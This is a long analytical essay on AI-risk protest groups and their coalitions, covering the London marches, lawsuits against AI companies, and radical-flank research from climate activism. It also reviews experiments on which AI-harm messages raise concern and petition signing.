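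State officials have also combined present harms and loss of control in their lawsuits. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, then asked the judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They also want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Mediafax's *Google, OpenAI și alte trei companii AI, date în judecată* reported that the court in the non-profits' case had not ruled on a freeze by mid-November.

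### Three marches in London

PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together in London on 28 February 2026. That autumn they held separate marches two weeks apart, both from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street.

| March | Organisers | Demands | Reported allies | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | Company leaders to support a pause; citizens' assemblies on AI | Global Action Plan, which campaigns against data centres | About 300 at its peak; 500 over the day by Pull the Plug's count (Transformer) |
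| 21 November | PauseAI UK | A halt to the development of frontier models | None | "Hundreds" (Anews) or roughly 1,000 |
| 5 December | Pull the Plug | "People-led regulation"; a pause in data centre expansion | Amnesty International, Good Law Project, Black Lives Matter UK, local data centre groups | "Hundreds" (Anews) |

The higher figure for 21 November comes from ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026).

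In February PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told marchers that they disagreed about many things but had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". They had very different ideas of what that meant. A musician told Transformer that he wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because AI companies were copying artists' work. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, wrote afterwards that the day felt like "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". Understanding AI quotes him as saying he was willing to form alliances but didn't feel the other group was cooperating with him.

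The separate marches had more consistent messages. The three marchers interviewed in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* on 21 November all spoke of human extinction, and one added that cybersecurity was a separate but also important concern. On 5 December a bookkeeper named Jacqueline told ETV Bharat that AI was taking jobs, farmland and water while people at the top grew rich. The messages still overlapped somewhat, since a banner reading "Stop AI before it stops us" would have suited either march.

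Neither group seems to have lost many supporters by marching separately. But both had gained from the publicity around Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation, so a joint march in the autumn might have been larger.

Neither group seems to have publicly explained why they marched separately. They do disagree about tactics. In October, according to Formosa Deportiva, Fournes called the kind of direct action Pull the Plug uses "extremely counterproductive" because AI companies could use it to portray campaigners as criminals. That disagreement could be a reason to avoid a joint event, but it isn't a split, and neither group has announced one.

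The two groups took their supporters to the same prime minister with different requests, so they weren't dividing the labour much either. To do that, one might have lobbied ministers while the other fought planning applications. Most likely, each had grown large enough to hold its own march and preferred its own demand. "Slow down" had brought them together in February, when nobody had to say what should slow down or who should decide.

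### Where agreement breaks

Water is the clearest example of a reason that one group gives and another finds embarrassing. In September 2025 hundreds of people attended a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, to oppose a data centre reportedly meant for Meta. More than 100 spoke against it, and almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. Press reports of local opposition across the United States also cite water more often than any other reason. But Understanding AI points out that data centres use little water compared with factories, farms or leisure, and some safety advocates agree. A large data centre could still strain a small town's supply in a dry region. Electricity is a stronger complaint nationally, because data centres use a lot of it and all customers sometimes have to pay for upgrading the grid.

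In Sunstein's account, people can support the same decision and keep quiet about each other's reasons. That is harder at a rally, where a safety campaigner who shares the stage with someone exaggerating water use has to correct an ally or let the audience believe something she thinks is false. People's reasons also affect which concessions they will accept. If a data center developer installed a cooling system that reuses its water, residents who cared mainly about water might withdraw their objection, and the company could still train a dangerous model there.

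People who fear the same thing can still disagree over whether to seek a ban or safety rules. Supporters of safety rules want companies to test their models and release the ones that pass. Supporters of a ban think no existing test could show superintelligence to be safe, and may worry that rules would give the public false confidence. The Pro-Human AI Declaration includes both a prohibition on superintelligence and independent safety standards, so its signatories have not had to choose. Governments may force the choice by refusing a ban and considering a smaller measure, as Britain's has done with ControlAI's bill.

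Local groups may stop once they win. Understanding AI doubts that people who have kept a data centre out of their own neighbourhood will go on to campaign about AI more broadly, and the developer can apply to build in the next county. Some campaigners do look beyond their own area. Opponents of planned data centres travelled from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff for the march on 5 December, although they still had local projects to stop. Action to Protect Rural Scotland is more likely to last, because it is a permanent charity that covers the whole country.

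### Is it easier to block than to build?

Of the four American efforts, only the defence of state laws has achieved its immediate aim, and it was also the only one that just needed to keep the law as it was. Local campaigns have also blocked data centres. People can oppose a proposal for different reasons, and if they win they don't need to agree on what happens next. Supporters of a new law have to choose its details, and each choice may give an ally a reason to leave. American lawmaking also favours opponents, because a bill has to get through committees, two chambers and usually the president, and they need to stop it only once.

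Groups that all want to protect children from chatbots have disagreed about which law would do it. In March 2026 a coalition of child-safety groups joined privacy and technology groups in a letter urging OpenAI to withdraw a California ballot measure on children's use of AI. Common Sense Media, one of the best-known American children's groups, had sponsored the measure with OpenAI. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that signed the letter, said that the measure's protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue.

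Mixed coalitions sometimes get new laws passed, as the one behind the Big Ask did with its climate law. Its members had a specific bill to support, and they shared an overall goal, as Cathy Rogers says the climate movement does generally. AI groups have plenty of bills to support but no shared goal, since some want safer AI, some want less AI, and others mainly want it under different ownership.

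Campaigners can stop once they have defeated a bill, but if a judge granted a freeze on frontier development, it would still have to be defined and enforced. Somebody would have to decide whether a new model was "more capable" than the last, when it might be better at mathematics and worse at writing. Inspectors would have to check what the companies were training. Foreign developers could carry on unless governments negotiated a treaty, and the plaintiffs would then need to agree on what the treaty should allow.

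## Do confrontational protests help or harm moderate groups?

Groups that campaign separately can still affect each other's reputations. A politician who reads that Pull the Plug interrupted an industry dinner may become more willing to meet ControlAI, or may decide to avoid everyone who campaigns on AI. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the effect, good or bad, that a movement's more extreme groups have on support for its moderate ones.

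### How the effect could work

A radical group can help moderates through contrast. Someone who thought a petition for AI testing was alarmist may find it reasonable after seeing protesters block a company's doors. Officials may also prefer to deal with moderates if the alternative is radicals.

Disruption can help moderate groups even when people don't compare them with radical ones, because it draws attention to the issue. When Extinction Rebellion blocked central London for ten days in 2019, the share of British people who named the environment among the country's most important issues rose from about 18% to 28%, according to *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (Waging Nonviolence, 2022), written by the then head of Social Change Lab.

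The harm comes mainly through association, because people who know little about a movement may judge all of it by its most visible members. Governments may also respond to radicals with laws that restrict everyone. Britain tightened its protest laws after road blockades by Extinction Rebellion and another climate group, Insulate Britain.

Groups can be radical in their demands, their tactics or both. ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, a radical demand, but pursues it through letters and meetings. Pull the Plug asks for citizens' assemblies, a fairly mild demand, and interrupts conferences to get them. Tactics also vary widely in whom they affect and how severely. A hunger strike harms only the striker, a motorway blockade disrupts thousands of strangers, and a firebomb could kill someone.

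The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven American civil-rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. Donations grew roughly five- to sevenfold around the peak of radical action in the early 1960s, and moderate groups such as the NAACP received more of the new money than radical ones. But his records can't show what donors would have given without the radicals, so researchers have turned to experiments to study that question.

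### Experiments with invented groups

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, asked 1,656 people to read one of several descriptions of an invented climate group. The group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its tactics also varied: it either held marches and teach-ins, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which lobbied, petitioned and demonstrated peacefully.

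Support for the second group averaged 73 out of 100 among people who had read about the stone-throwers, compared with 69 among those who had not. Willingness to sign its petition or attend its events rose from 49 to 53. An earlier experiment on animal rights, with 1,116 people, found a similar gain in support. The radical groups lost support in both experiments, but support for the wider cause did not fall. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

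The first group's demand had no clear effect on support for the second group in either experiment. This suggests that a group's tactics, rather than its demands, make another group look moderate by contrast, so calls for a total halt to AI may not make a testing law look modest. Legislators bargaining over a bill may respond differently from members of the public reading a description.

The experiments probably exaggerate the benefit. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which made the contrast hard to miss, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments also can't isolate the effect of peaceful disruption, because the radical group in the animal rights experiment blocked traffic but also sometimes advocated violence. Waging Nonviolence presents the results as applying only to nonviolent radicals, which is hard to reconcile with the stones and bottles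 in the experiments.

In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) reported two similar experiments with less consistent results. In the first, 485 British people read a fictitious news article about two groups of students protesting against a university's cuts to its greener catering. Both groups were peaceful in one version and violent in another. In a third, the main group was peaceful, but the other harassed people and injured a security guard. Willingness to support the peaceful main group by joining its protests, donating or sharing its posts averaged 4.1 on a seven-point scale when the other group was violent, compared with 3.4 when both were peaceful.

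The second experiment, with 455 participants, described a campaign against fracking in the United States. This time the radicals rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed a company's property. Support for the moderates rose only from 3.6 to 3.8, which could have been chance, and the gain was clear only among people who already had strong environmental sympathies. The comparison had a larger effect on the radicals, whose support averaged 1.9 when the other group was peaceful and 2.7 when both were violent.

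The fracking article mentioned that the groups had once been a single group and had split over tactics, while the catering article gave no such history. Dasch and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain the results, but they did not test it. If they are right, it matters for PauseAI, since Stop AI's founders came from that group.

### Just Stop Oil

Social Change Lab studied real protests by Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. For five days in November 2022, Just Stop Oil members climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance, so it commissioned a nationally representative survey just before the protests and questioned 1,415 of the same people afterwards.

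Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established and much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. This before-and-after comparison can't show that the protests caused the rise, because everyone surveyed lived in Britain, where the protests took place, so there was no comparison group. News coverage of COP27, the annual United Nations climate summit, may also have affected support, since the summit opened the day before the protests began and was in the news throughout.

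The lab's better evidence comes from comparing individuals. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased most also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth. This might be because people who followed the summit closely heard more about both groups, but the lab replies that such people should then have become keener on climate policies too, and it found no such link. This is reasonable, but the measure of awareness was poor. In reply to a reader, the lab disclosed that around 60% of respondents had also claimed to know of an organisation that did not exist.

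Even if the effect is real, it was small, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil were no more willing to sign a petition for Friends of the Earth, donate to it or attend its events. There were also weak signs of polarisation, in that people who already disliked environmental groups became slightly less supportive of climate policies.

An earlier survey had more encouraging results. After Just Stop Oil blockaded oil depots in April 2022, the share of people willing to take some form of climate action rose by 1.7 percentage points. Only 18.1% supported the protests, but support for the group's policies did not fall. Social Change Lab suspects that the choice of target explains the better results, since blocking a depot inconveniences the oil industry more than the public.

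Later studies also found that people can dislike protesters without turning against their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, who read about either peaceful rallies or blockades with spray paint. Reading about the blockades made people think worse of the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider movement.

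Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from the largest of these experiments, a British trial that used real news coverage. In the trial, 2,573 people each read one of 100 randomly chosen articles about disruptive protests, and 649 others read none. Readers were more likely to name the environment as a top national problem, and support for three environmental policies was 3% higher, from a baseline of 47%. But they were 5% less likely to call themselves environmentalists. That could make recruitment harder for moderate groups too, although the trial found no change in what people intended to do.

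Radicals can also take attention away from moderates. In April 2023 Extinction Rebellion, which had given up its most disruptive tactics, held a peaceful march that drew 30,000 people. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that newspapers still mentioned Just Stop Oil more often than Extinction Rebellion that month. Much of the coverage of Just Stop Oil was about the disruption. A news database filed the articles most often under "civil unrest", and tennis, which the group had disrupted at Wimbledon, came up almost as often as climate change.

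Berglund and colleagues conclude that Just Stop Oil did not turn the public against Britain's climate targets and made new oil and gas licences a more prominent issue. They are less sure of its effect on the wider movement, and describe the survey evidence that confrontational protest helps moderate groups as very slight. Five Just Stop Oil members received prison sentences of four to five years in 2024.

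### Insulate Britain

In autumn 2021, members of Insulate Britain repeatedly sat down on motorways to demand that the government insulate the country's homes, starting with social housing. After three weeks, 72% of the public opposed the protests, according to a YouGov poll cited by InfluenceWatch. But national newspapers had printed the group's demands, according to the University of Bristol's *Insulate Britain*, and few people had previously thought much about loft insulation.

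In February 2022 the group announced that it had failed. Two months later the Labour Party added home insulation to its platform, and in November the Conservative government announced a £1 billion insulation scheme. Climate Emergency Fund's *Great Britain dedicates 1 billion pounds to home insulation* credits the protests, but the fund gives money to disruptive climate groups and has an interest in their success. Social Change Lab also credits the protests with drawing much more attention to insulation, and Transformer reports that more moderate groups working on the issue then made progress.

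Rising energy bills are at least as good an explanation. The Earthbound Report's *What can we learn from Insulate Britain?* (2022), published the day after the group's announcement, noted that the cost of living was all over the news and that the need for insulation had never been more obvious. Any government might have paid for insulation when voters were angry about heating bills they couldn't afford. The protests may have helped by making insulation a familiar answer before the crisis, but the order of events doesn't show how much they contributed.

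### When the flank is violent

Violence has a worse record. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, compared 106 mostly peaceful campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. Of the 48 that took place alongside an armed struggle, 22 succeeded (46%), compared with 35 of the 58 without one (60%). With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance.

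Campaigns did worst when the armed group had emerged from within them, succeeding in 12 of 29 cases, compared with 10 of 19 when the group was separate. After allowing for population, campaigns with an armed group also had about half as many participants, roughly 50,000 compared with 100,000. Violence may have frightened people away, but activists may also have taken up arms because too few people were joining the campaign.

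These campaigns were much larger and more dangerous than anything in AI advocacy, and American research offers a closer comparison. Chenoweth and Schock cite the political scientist Omar Wasow's finding that voters near violent protests in the 1960s and 1970s were more likely to vote Republican, while frequent peaceful protest helped Democrats. Haines had found that moderate civil-rights groups received more donations in the same period, so a radical flank can bring a movement more money but lose it votes.

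### Interrupting the AI industry

Pull the Plug, which has only about 300 people, is the AI group that most resembles the climate radicals, and some of its members came from Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion. In September 2026, one of them climbed on a chair at a London conference with speakers from OpenAI and Amazon. She told the audience that, at best, the men in charge of AI were "completely incompetent". The clip received 153,000 likes on Instagram and the Washington Post picked it up, according to Formosa Deportiva.

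Maxime Fournes of PauseAI expects such tactics to provoke "an immune response" from society. The British climate research supports him only in part, since it suggests that people will dislike Pull the Plug for its behaviour but that few will oppose AI regulation as a result. Social Change Lab's reasoning also suggests that Pull the Plug has chosen its targets well, because interrupting a conference annoys the industry and hardly anyone else.

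AI campaigners may also gain more from attention than from persuasion, since most people already say they want stricter rules. One reader of the Just Stop Oil results, who had studied how media coverage affects policy, argued that radical tactics work best on issues that already have public support, because they can force a subject onto the agenda but are poor at converting opponents. This argument would support using disruption to campaign for AI regulation in general, but less clearly for a ban on superintelligence, which many people have never considered.

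Pull the Plug probably isn't extreme enough to make PauseAI look moderate. Shouting at a dinner is much milder than throwing stones at employees' cars. Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI are more confrontational, and one of the group's members has been jailed, but few people outside the field have heard of it.

### A threat and a firebomb

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after the authorities and its security staff warned of a threat, purportedly from an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Transformer reported at the time that Stop AI and PauseAI both issued statements condemning violence.

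Five months later, early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested the suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He was reportedly carrying a list of other AI executives' names and home addresses. He had posted messages on PauseAI's chat server and written elsewhere online about the existential risk from AI. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

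PauseAI had good reason to respond quickly. Chenoweth and Schock cite research on the American anti-abortion movement which found that moderate groups could benefit from other groups' extreme rhetoric, but had to distance themselves once those groups used violence. But a condemnation can't undo the suspect's link to PauseAI. He apparently acted alone, so the public had no separate radical group to compare with PauseAI, and PauseAI itself was the best-known organisation connected with him.

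Many people online were less shocked than the campaigners. Transformer found Instagram users, many posting under their full names, who joked about the attack or asked how to pay the suspect's bail. These comments show that some people hated AI executives enough to celebrate, but people who were appalled had less reason to post. To learn whether the attack changed support for AI regulation, a pollster would need to survey the same people before and after it, and would have trouble separating its effect from that of other news, as Social Change Lab did with COP27. Seven months later, voters sided against the industry in almost every local ballot on data centres, so if there was a backlash, it did not protect the industry in those votes.

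Some of the violence had nothing to do with superintelligence. Also in April, someone fired shots into an Indianapolis politician's home in protest at plans for a data centre. In September, vandals broke windows at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and someone left graffiti calling for data centres to burn. In a newspaper report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at Leiden University, said more people could turn to violence if demands for democratic control of AI go unmet. PauseAI can expel members who break its rules, but it has no control over non-members.

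### Can people tell the groups apart?

The benefit of a radical flank depends on people seeing moderates and radicals as separate groups. Simpson and colleagues warn that if opponents persuade the public that the two are the same, the benefit could shrink or turn into harm. In Britain, the Conservative government and right-leaning newspapers similarly tried to link Just Stop Oil to the Labour Party.

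An opponent of AI regulation could find plenty of evidence tying moderate groups to confrontational ones, given the shared donors and staff that worry Anton Leicht. PauseAI's largest funder, the Future of Life Institute, also lobbies governments. Pull the Plug's backer is an anonymous person who works in the AI industry, so outsiders can't check whether that person also supports more moderate groups.

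Shared staff may not matter if the public doesn't notice. Novara Media's *Goodbye to Just Stop Oil. Or Is It?* says that Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion had many people in common, and argues that Extinction Rebellion could move to milder protests because Just Stop Oil had taken over the disruptive ones. But Social Change Lab measured a gain for Friends of the Earth, a separate organisation that half the country already supported. It didn't measure whether Extinction Rebellion also gained.

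AI groups are also much less well known. The researchers asked participants in the experiments to read about both groups, but a person who sees Stop AI on the news may never hear of ControlAI, and so has nothing to compare it with. Social Change Lab cautions that its finding may hold best for large movements in which people can easily distinguish radicals from moderates. This may be harder with AI groups because some have similar names, such as PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race.

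Politicians can tell moderate groups from radical ones more easily than the public can. ControlAI's staff meet politicians in person, and a parliamentary aide can find out in a few minutes that the group organises no demonstrations. Research on the women's movement in Texas, also cited by Chenoweth and Schock, found that moderates won over political leaders partly by publicly distancing themselves from radicals. PauseAI has done some of this by forbidding its volunteers to break the law and criticising direct action.

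However, groups that keep their distance from each other can't look like one large movement. PauseAI drew a bigger crowd by marching with Pull the Plug in February 2026, but this also encouraged people to think of the two groups as allies. Their separate marches that autumn may not have done much to correct this, since they followed the same route and a passer-by could easily have taken them for the same group.

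## Experiments on which messages raise concern and action

People who notice a march may still not care about its warning or act on it. Advocates used to argue about which warnings raise concern and lead to action mainly from psychology and their own experience. Since 2025, several research teams have tested warnings on the public, and at first sight their results seem to conflict.

Part of the reason is that the teams measured different things. Some asked people how worried they were. Others asked whether people would sign a petition or write to a representative, and a few offered a real petition and counted the signatures. A warning can make people more worried without leading them to act, so campaigners need to know what a study measured before relying on it.

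### Does extinction crowd out other worries?

If the distraction hypothesis is true of individuals, people who have just read about extinction should worry less about bias or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting any data. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

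The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Even people who had just read about extinction were much more concerned about biased decisions and job losses than about extinction, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Both authors are political scientists at that university.

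This is good evidence that a warning about extinction doesn't make readers forget about present harms. But participants read a few headlines and answered questions in the same session, so the experiments can't show what years of such warnings would do.

The experiments also can't show whether warnings of extinction distract institutions from present harms. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but an editor has one front page, a foundation has a fixed budget, and a parliament has limited days for legislation. Warnings of extinction could take up that space, money and time even if every reader kept worrying about bias. To find out, researchers would have to look at what editors, funders and governments did.

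Some records from 2023, when extinction was prominent in the news, give mixed evidence on whether this drew attention away from present harms. That August the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded to campaign against biased AI. The foundation's 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years, so this funder at least had not lost interest. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers argued that existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms.

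People can quickly become more worried about catastrophe. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% reported more concern and 80% more support for federal regulation. These figures are probably too high, because participants judged their own change of mind and could guess which answer the researcher hoped for. Hoes and Gilardi avoided that problem by comparing separate groups of readers.

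### Making people choose between messages

To find out which messages would make people act, Trippenbach and colleagues used best-worst scaling (also called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff), in which people repeatedly pick the best and worst items from short lists. The two lead authors work at the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

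An online survey on 20 and 21 October 2025 asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The aim was to find messages that would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. The answers were weighted to match the population by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

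Each participant answered 15 questions with four messages each, so they saw each of the 18 messages about 3.3 times. The whole sample saw each message about 3,500 times. A simple way to score a message is to subtract how often people picked it as worst from how often they picked it as best, then divide by how often they saw it. For example, if people picked a message as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times in 3,500 showings, it would score (1,200 − 500) / 3,500, or 0.2. If they picked it equally often as best and worst, it would score zero.

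This method has an advantage over asking people to rate each message out of ten, since many people give high marks to everything. But it only ranks messages against each other. People pick one best and one worst message in every question, so some messages have to do badly even if all 18 would bring in signatures. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of them could give the same answers as someone who never signs anything.

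Jobs were the top-ranked theme. Messages about children also did very well, and the three of them scored more consistently than those on any other theme. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Participants more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall. It came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, however, so the description of it in the paper's abstract as the lowest theme "across all demographics" is slightly too strong.

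Three messages are a small sample of a theme. One message on mental health, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it lowered the score of the whole theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. Wording may also have lowered the score for existential risk, which is harder to explain in a sentence than losing a job. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public". If he is right, a short message about extinction does badly partly because most people have never heard the argument behind it.

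The ranking doesn't fit well with the theory that people shut out reminders of death. Weapons of mass destruction can kill millions, yet messages about them ranked above those on inequality and mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that current fears about security raised the scores for weapons messages. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that their psychological explanations apply to AI.

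Their focus groups also raise a doubt about the top theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs might therefore persuade people to retrain rather than contact their senators.

None of the 18 messages was about electricity, water or the climate, although data centres were already drawing local protests. The ranking therefore can't show whether a message about jobs would have outranked one about the environment.

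### Eleven harms and a real petition

In a March 2026 trial with 3,467 British adults, Social Change Lab compared how 11 arguments about AI's harms affected willingness to act. Environmental damage ranked first and extinction last, according to Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*. On the lab's index, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

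A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab set the strongest argument at 100 and scaled the rest against it. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act, and the gap between 14 and 100 could represent a large or a small difference in willingness.

More than a quarter of the participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is much better evidence than a stated intention, but this figure covers the whole sample. The lab's account in Truthout ranks the arguments by how willing people said they were to act, and doesn't give a signing rate for each one. So the trial doesn't yet show that the environmental argument produced more signatures than the one about extinction.

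The lab had planned to measure intentions alongside actions such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group, according to its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. The proposal lists Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent funders. That fund has since moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI, so it has an interest in a finding that favours environmental arguments. The lab preregistered the trial and assigned participants at random, which makes it harder for a funder's interests to affect the analysis but doesn't ensure that all 11 arguments were equally well written.

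Anger correlated more strongly with willingness to act than any other emotion did, including fear. People were also more willing to act on harms that were already happening, and on harms to others, especially people they felt responsible for. The Swaddle's *Anger About Climate Change Is Actually Productive, Says Research* reports a similar result from a survey of 2,000 adults, in which anger predicted climate activism seven times as strongly as hope did. Fear was a better predictor of support for climate policies, so a frightening message may win people's agreement even if it doesn't lead them to protest.

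These findings don't establish that campaigners can recruit people by making them angry, because neither team assigned people at random to feel anger. People who were already inclined to protest may simply get angry more easily. If so, a leaflet that made readers angrier would not bring in anyone new.

### Leading up to catastrophe

Seismic and Social Change Lab compared harms with each other. Engagious, an American research firm, combined several harms in one story that started with familiar ones and built up to catastrophe. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing frame bridging on AI.

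Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups the firm held with conservative and liberal men and women, one round in late July 2026 and another in August. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about it from moment to moment.

The script began with jobs, data centres, harm to children, privacy and the sense that AI is dehumanising. It then covered emerging problems, followed by catastrophic ones, such as people using AI to cause mass harm or gain control over others, and AI itself threatening humanity. It ended with six remedies, including government testing, compulsory incident reports, an emergency "kill switch" and more say for residents over data centres.

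In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as evidence that a catastrophe was possible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious says the new version had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that the later dangers no longer sounded like scaremongering.

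Nate Soares advises campaigners to point out that the heads of AI companies share the fear of extinction. This may work on politicians and liberals, but the July result suggests it could fail with conservative voters, who seem to need an example of something that has already gone wrong.

However, the researchers changed more than the example. In the August script, they also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, after which participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* themselves. They had also dropped a claim that AI makes people stupid, which AI users did not believe about themselves. Any of these changes could have made the script more convincing. No comparison group heard about catastrophe without the present harms, so nobody can tell whether the order mattered. Engagious measured reactions rather than signatures, and it didn't say how many people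 took part or who paid for the work.

In July, participants supported all six remedies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for testing or incident reports may therefore not need to convince the public of the risk of extinction. A campaign to ban superintelligence probably would need to, though a ban was not among the six remedies. Some conservative men worried that China would keep developing AI if the United States held back, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. Conservatives were more willing to accept a specific measure than "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

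### The gap between saying and signing

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), about 43% of people asked said they would sign a petition about AI and automation. Only about 3% signed, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would.

The study covered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024, with funding from the Italian province of Bolzano. Some participants read a statement by a fictitious politician about how AI and automation would affect the economy. The politician promised higher productivity and new jobs in the optimistic version, warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions in the pessimistic version, and did both in the balanced version. A control group read no statement. The researchers then offered everyone a choice of three petitions on Change.org.

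The pessimistic statement, which warned about jobs, raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points but had no clear effect on how many said they were willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced that willingness by about three points. When the researchers questioned 2,991 people again two months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on the policies people wanted.

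The real signatures could have shown more, but the researchers couldn't match them to the statement each person had read. The polling company also required the Change.org link to come at the end of the survey, when participants may have lost interest. Social Change Lab's much higher rate, more than a quarter, may be due as much to an easier signing process as to better arguments.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured real petition signatures. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and three universities, ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes. The chatbot tried to persuade some participants to sign a petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or animal welfare, while a control group discussed something unpolitical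 with it. To count as having signed, a participant had to go to another website and enter a name and email address.

The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions that changed people's attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation between attitude change and signing of 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight in the second. Neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

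These correlations come from only 15 and eight versions, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate link. In the second experiment, all eight strategies also worked about equally well, raising signing by 16 to 24 points, which left little difference for attitudes to predict. A more persuasive result is that giving people many facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst of the eight ways to get signatures. Getting people to plan exactly when and how they would act, for example, got more signatures.

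The chatbots changed attitudes mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, but gained signatures mostly from people who already had. Most of the public already wants stricter rules on AI, so AI campaigners are usually talking to supporters. A clear request and an easy way to respond may help campaigners more than further facts about the danger. However, the experiments used paid participants in live conversations, so the results may not apply to unpaid audiences or to leaflets, which can't answer questions.

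People are also poor judges of what would move them, which is a problem for any method that asks them to choose the best message. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a Facebook trial of climate advertisements. People told researchers beforehand that gentle, polite appeals would motivate them, but when the advertisements were shown to 350,000 users, urgent appeals did better, particularly with pictures of climate damage. Seismic's participants were making the same kind of prediction when they picked messages about jobs. But the Facebook researchers counted clicks, and clicking on an advertisement takes even less commitment than signing a petition.

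Actions that cost money are harder to influence. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* reports a test of ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted attitudes by between one and four percentage points, but none increased donations.

### Changing the reason or changing the demand

Climate campaigners have also wondered whether to connect a distant danger to things people already care about. In 2016 the political scientists Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath tested this in two survey experiments with a total of 1,675 Americans. Instead of citing the risks of climate change, they argued that cutting emissions would bring new jobs and technology, stronger communities or better health. None of these arguments reliably increased support more than the usual argument about climate risks.

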